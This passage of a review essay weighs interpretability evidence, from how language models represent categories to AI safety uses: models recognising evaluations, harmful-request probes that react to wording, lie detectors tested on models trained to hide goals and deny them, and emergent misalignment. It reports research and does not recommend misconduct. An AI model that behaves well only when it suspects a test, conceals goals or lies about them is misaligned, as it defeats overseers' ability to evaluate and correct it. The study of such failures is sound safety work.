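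The controls don't rule out word frequency or co-occurrence as explanations. Shuffling the parents at the same level reduced accuracy to below 2%, so the maps do more than distinguish countries from continents. Random directions of the same size almost never changed the answer. But "Tokyo" is associated with "Japan" as well as being part of it, and neither control separates association from membership. Sakata and colleagues checked whether edits worked better for popular entities, using Wikipedia page views, and found weak correlations of 0.125 to 0.216, but page views are a poor measure of how often two particular names occur together. Sakata and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the number of these co-occurrences in training text predicted how well linear maps of this kind worked.

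In their most ambitious test, they edited only a place's country and checked whether its region and continent changed too. When they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco in Llama 3.1 8B, the model also ranked Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia. Of the location edits that should have changed all three levels, 30% changed the country, 56% the region and 63% the continent. In at least a third of cases, the continent changed but the country did not, so the model can't have inferred the new continent from a new country in those cases. Adding a direction for "part of Morocco" may just make the model more likely to choose anything associated with Morocco, including Africa.

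### Extending a property to members of a category

Property inheritance tests whether a model applies a category's properties to its members. If all birds have some property, robins have it too. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) tested 22 models with invented animals and real properties. A model should give "can fly" a higher probability after "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug" than after the same words with "penguin" in place of "robin".

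The models averaged 68.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They did about as well on plain sentences about the same animals (67.1%), so they weren't just repeating familiar phrases. But they could still have succeeded by associating "robin" with "fly". To control for this, Misra and colleagues mentioned both animals in every prompt, called the penguin a "dax", and compared the probability of "can fly" after "a wug" and after "a dax". Average accuracy fell to 59.2% when the penguin came first and to 47.2% when it came second.

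GPT-J, the largest of the models in the main test, did worst in the second case. Even on properties it had learned, it scored about 24%, too far below chance to be guessing. It was apparently assigning the property to whichever invented animal was mentioned last, a rule based on word order. But the test also requires a model to keep track of which name belongs to which animal, so a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the categories. These models are also far weaker than current ones.

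Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, reversed the design by using real categories and an invented property. They asked four models with 2 to 9 billion weights questions such as "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?" Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members. The rest consisted of a category and a non-member that was either very similar to the category or very different from it.

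The test is informative because it includes things that are similar to a category but don't belong to it. On a measure derived from people's judgements of which of three objects is the odd one out, "bee" is more similar to "bird" (0.92) than "penguin" is (0.82). A model that relied on similarity would therefore extend a property of birds to bees more readily than to penguins.

With this measure, the models answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly. On average, they favoured "yes" for members and "no" for non-members, except that Llama 3 8B leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members. Greater similarity also made "yes" more likely for both members and non-members. Similarity affects people's judgements too. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which people extended a property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agreed that both are birds. A similarity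 effect therefore does not prove that a model lacks categories.

### Membership and similarity inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to look for a part of the activations that records whether the second thing is a kind of the first. If they copied that part from a question about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids, the answer should change from "no" to "yes". They fitted the search on a balanced mixture of pairs. They then tested it on similar pairs and on a harder set, which contained only dissimilar members and similar non-members. These are the best scores for interchange intervention accuracy, using the measure from human judgements:

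| Model | Balanced pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The drop was only 0.03 to 0.05 with a second measure of similarity, based on the contexts in which words occur. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

In another version, they fitted the search only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, so membership and similarity always gave the same answer. Scores on the hard pairs then fell substantially in every model. As in the question-formation experiments, the training data fit two rules, but here the model was already trained and only the search was being fitted. The result shows that similarity is easier for the search to find, not that the model relies on it more than on membership.

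Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are "fundamentally entangled". The drop after balanced fitting supports some mixing, but the models' own mistakes are a simpler explanation for part of it. The scores on balanced pairs are almost the same as the models' ordinary accuracy on these questions. If a model misclassifies bees as birds, copying its record of that classification will give the wrong answer even if the search has found the right place. The researchers also didn't look for a separate record of similarity. If they could find one and change it without affecting membership, the two would not be entangled.

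### Comparison with the evidence for syntax

The evidence that models represent categories of meaning is fairly good, and comparable to the evidence that they represent grammatical number. Models mostly extend invented properties to the right things, and interventions on their activations change their answers. But the evidence that they use a hierarchy of meaning is weaker than it is for syntax, mainly because word associations are harder to remove from the test. Gulordava and colleagues could replace every content word in a sentence without changing its structure. Replacing "corgi" with a random noun removes the relation under test, while keeping it leaves in everything the model associates with corgis.

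The experiments on question formation controlled the training data, but none of these studies of meaning did. A comparable experiment on meaning would use invented categories as well as invented properties. The training text could state that wugs are a kind of dax and daxes a kind of fep, but mention wugs much more often alongside an unrelated category. A model that relied on association would extend a new property of feps to members of the unrelated category before extending it to wugs.

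A simpler test, which could be run on existing models, is to ask whether a property extends from dogs to corgis and from corgis to dogs. Anything true of all dogs is true of corgis, but the reverse need not hold. How similar the words "dog" and "corgi" are, and how often they occur together, doesn't depend on which comes first, so a model that relied only on those facts would extend properties equally readily in both directions.

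## What a reliable separation would change for AI safety

Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it refuses dangerous requests and tells the truth. A model can pass because it has learned a general rule, because it reacts to a cue in the wording, because it saw the test in training, or because it recognises that it is being tested. The test result is the same in each case, but the model's behaviour elsewhere would differ. Similarly, the small transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* agreed on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones.

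Suppose a model refuses the test request "Write an email that tricks my grandfather into giving me his bank password." The table shows what each explanation predicts for three other prompts, assuming that a model which recognises tests follows the rule only when it thinks it is being tested.

| New prompt | General rule against fraud | Cue: the word "tricks" | Memorised test item | Recognises tests |
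|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test request for the same fraud, without the word "tricks" | refuses | helps | helps | refuses |
| A test question about how a magician tricks an audience | helps | refuses | helps | helps |
| The original request, from a real customer | refuses | refuses | refuses | helps |

The developer can try the first two prompts before release. The third is harder to try because anything the developer sends is a test, and the developer can at most make it look like ordinary use.

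### Tests that models have seen or can recognise

Published test questions spread across the web and can end up in the training data of later models. A developer can check for this by testing whether a model recites the questions verbatim, but a model that fails to recite a question may still have memorised its answer. The developer can also write new questions of the same kind and compare scores. If the new questions are no harder but the model scores much lower on them, it probably memorised the old ones. Neither check requires access to the model's internals.

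New questions don't help if the model can tell that they are a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that identified it as an evaluation. The probability that an evaluation scored higher than an ordinary conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89; guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in all three company families they compared, and those companies have since released stronger models.

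Some of the ability to recognise tests depends on style. When six models judged ordinary coding sessions, all six rated the ones written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. Which model wrote a session explained 11% of the variation in scores, though it has no bearing on whether the session was a test. Li and colleagues also point out that asking directly gives an upper limit, because a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may not act on it.

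*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, which seems to offer a way to check whether a model recognises a test without asking it. But Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, showed that such a probe can succeed by detecting the prompt's format. The usual training data contrast benchmark questions, often multiple-choice, with casual user requests. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: conversational text from a test dataset and user requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of prompts that probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

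| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Users' requests | Users' requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The top row is convincing evidence that the ordinary probe detects format. The bottom row is weaker evidence that a better probe detects purpose, because each kind of prompt came from a different source and the probe trained on samples from all of them. The conversational test items were opening lines from a dialogue dataset and hardly look like tests on their own, so a probe that identifies every one of them may have learned to recognise the dataset.

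Models' own judgements about whether they are being tested also depend on format. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 could tell tests from ordinary conversations better than chance. On Devbunova's prompts, several of the stronger models fell to about chance; Gemma 2 9B, for example, dropped from 0.676 to 0.508.

It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Across 35 models, Nayan and colleagues found that telling a model a grader would assess its response lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18.0% to 13.2%. But telling it that the situation was real lowered compliance to 12.2%. If the models behaved well only when they suspected a test, that message should have raised compliance. They may become more careful after any reminder that their answer matters. Telling a model about a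 grader is also a poor way to study how it behaves when it has to recognise a test for itself.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The paper also cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. In an experiment it describes, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This directly shows that access to a model's internals can repair a test, but Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had built the difference into the model.

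### Refusals and monitors that react to wording

Shaib and colleagues found that whether a model refuses a harmful request depends partly on the request's sentence form as well as its content. Developers can add a second defence by training a probe to detect harmful requests from the model's activations. The probe takes little compute to run, but its output may also depend on wording.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones, then tested it on other datasets. The probes were over 98% accurate on familiar data, but one in Gemma 3 27B flagged only 16.5% of the harmful requests in one new dataset, while flagging 20.8% of the harmless requests in another. Lowering its threshold would not fix this, because it already flagged harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

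They used several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A simple classifier that counted words and short word sequences was 84% to 100% accurate on the familiar data, so the task didn't require understanding. They also had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Then they had it reword the harmless versions. These are the shares of harmless requests that the probes wrongly flagged, for one of the datasets:

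| Model | Same structure as the harmful request | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The middle column shows clearly that the probes relied on structure. The last column is harder to interpret, since a probe that classified any unfamiliar structure as harmless would give the same result. Rewording the harmful requests as well would have settled this. Either way, the problem lies in the probes' training, not in what the models can represent. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time, although some of the test requests had been public since 2023 and the models may have seen them before.

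Training probes on more varied data and reading the activations at a different point seem to help them work on unfamiliar datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work for a security company, used 13 datasets and held out each in turn for testing. They also added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and read the activations there. On one dataset of harmful requests, the instruction raised the probability that a Llama probe would rank a harmful request above a harmless one from 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to label the message "A" or "B", without explaining the labels, improved the ranking about as much as asking for "malicious" or "benign". Naming the real categories worked better only when false alarms had to be very rare. The probe works on unfamiliar datasets, but David and Fomin don't claim that it detects harmfulness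 itself.

### Lies, recitals and identical denials

A probe for deception has to distinguish a lie from a sentence that is only false. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes on responses from Llama 3.3 70B that were false but not deceptive. These were sarcastic remarks, answers in a game where every answer had to be wrong, and lines recited as an actor, such as "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these responses as deceptive.

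When the model paraphrased or translated lines that someone had written as lies, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of the responses. The content of a lie therefore wasn't enough to trigger them, and they may have responded to the model speaking falsely in its own voice or in a role. Some responses also included explanatory sentences, which could have lowered the scores because Gupta and colleagues averaged each probe's score over the whole response.

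Such probes are difficult to test on real lies because researchers have to know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hide something and confirmed from their written reasoning that they knew it. One model believed that its user was a woman, and it used the feminine ending in "je suis allée" when translating the user's words into French. When the user asked, it denied knowing their gender. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had been 81% to 85% accurate on models instructed to lie, but their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% on these trained models, where guessing would give 50%. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

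The best evidence that a probe can detect more than vocabulary comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained larger probes on about 163,000 transcripts, then tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, which only one of them had. With the reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts showed which denial was the lie, so no text classifier could have told them apart. The probe ranked the lie above the honest denial 99.5% of the time.

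The two models were trained differently, so their activations may have differed for reasons unrelated to lying. Comparisons within one model reduce this worry. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers, but not free-tier customers, towards a fictional company. With business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of this goal and wrongly flagged 2% of its honest denials of other goals. With free-tier customers, it flagged only 2% of denials of the hidden goal. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal in that setting, which is plausible but hard to check independently.

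The probe did less well on some of the other models. Its ranking accuracy was between 90% and 99.7% for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 81% and 83% for two, and 63% for one. A simpler measure that doesn't require reading the activations did about as well overall on these models. The researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. The median accuracy was 91.3% with this measure and 90.8% with the probe.

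### Forgetting a passage and forgetting its content

A developer might want a model to forget a passage because it is private or dangerous. Suppose a model has memorised someone's seven-digit phone number. Nothing else the model has learned implies those digits, so once they are removed, a guess has a one in ten million chance of being right. But if the model has memorised a page of dangerous instructions, and each step follows from textbook science, it may still be able to work out the steps after it can no longer recite the page.

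The curvature edit stops most recitation but preserves most of a model's other abilities, so it is suited to removing a memorised phone number or copyrighted novel. It offers much less protection against a memorised page of dangerous scientific information, because the model keeps the abilities it would use to reconstruct the content. To prevent reconstruction, a developer would also have to remove some of the underlying science, which would make the model less useful to students and doctors.

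The two goals also need different tests. For private text, the developer should try many different prompts, because memorised text that seems gone can reappear when the prompt changes slightly. For dangerous text, the developer should set problems that require the content but use none of the original wording, and compare the edited model with one that never saw the page. If the model that never saw the page solves the problems equally well, erasing it has achieved almost nothing.

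A model can infer some private facts without having memorised them. For example, a model that no longer stores someone's medical record might still infer their illness from a list of their prescriptions. Finding the components that store verbatim text would let a developer say which text the model can no longer reproduce, but the developer still wouldn't know which facts it could infer.

### When the general rule is harmful

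A model that has learned a general rule is not necessarily safer than one that follows surface patterns. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on a narrow task, writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. In unrelated conversations, the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI is superior to humans, an effect called emergent misalignment. If they had learned only a pattern about code, the harm would have been limited to the code they wrote.

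Later experiments make it less clear what the models learned. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless conversations about unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. Of its 918 coherent answers to general questions, 54 (5.9%) still counted as misaligned. Training on harmless answers with a scatological theme produced a rate of 4.5%. These figures are similar to the 4.0% that other researchers found after training on deliberately bad code, so some of the effect may occur whenever unusual training weakens a model's earlier safety training.

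The rates also depend heavily on the grading. For one model trained on a legal dataset, counting an alignment score of exactly 30 as misaligned raised the rate from 27% to 42%. Small differences between studies therefore mean little.

Evidence about mechanisms could help distinguish a harmful general rule from weakened safety training, and the two would call for different remedies. If disabling a component stopped the misconduct caused by training on insecure code but not that caused by training on unusual tastes, the two kinds of misconduct would have at least partly different causes. But even a perfect method for identifying general rules would show only how widely a behaviour is likely to spread, so someone would still have to judge whether the behaviour is good.

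### What wide testing can do without a mechanism

For many decisions, a developer doesn't need to know why a model misbehaves. Gupta and colleagues argue that evidence about behaviour alone can justify monitoring a model, investigating it further or disclosing a problem. They require causal evidence only for claims about causes and for safety arguments that have to hold in unfamiliar conditions. Cooney and colleagues similarly argue that a lie detector that responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour, can still help an auditor find problems.

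*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that models which deceive strategically usually state their intention in their written reasoning, so a monitor can also catch them from the text alone. This works only while models reason openly, and Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that models are becoming more capable without written reasoning.

Behavioural tests are weakest when a model can recognise them, or when the dangerous behaviour is too rare to appear in any reasonable number of tests. A reliable account of a model's internals would be most valuable in these cases, but so far the evidence that one can help comes mainly from models that researchers built with a known secret. Nobody can yet use a model's internals to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with at least 95% probability". Cooney and colleagues consider such claims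 well out of reach for current lie detectors.

This is difficult partly because safety researchers lack the known answers that grammar provides. A linguist can say that "keys" is the head of "the keys to the cabinet" without examining any model, so researchers can check a probe for sentence structure against that answer. They have no comparable way to know what a model believes. To test a lie detector, they need models whose lies they can already identify by other means, but the lies that matter most may be ones they can't identify that way.
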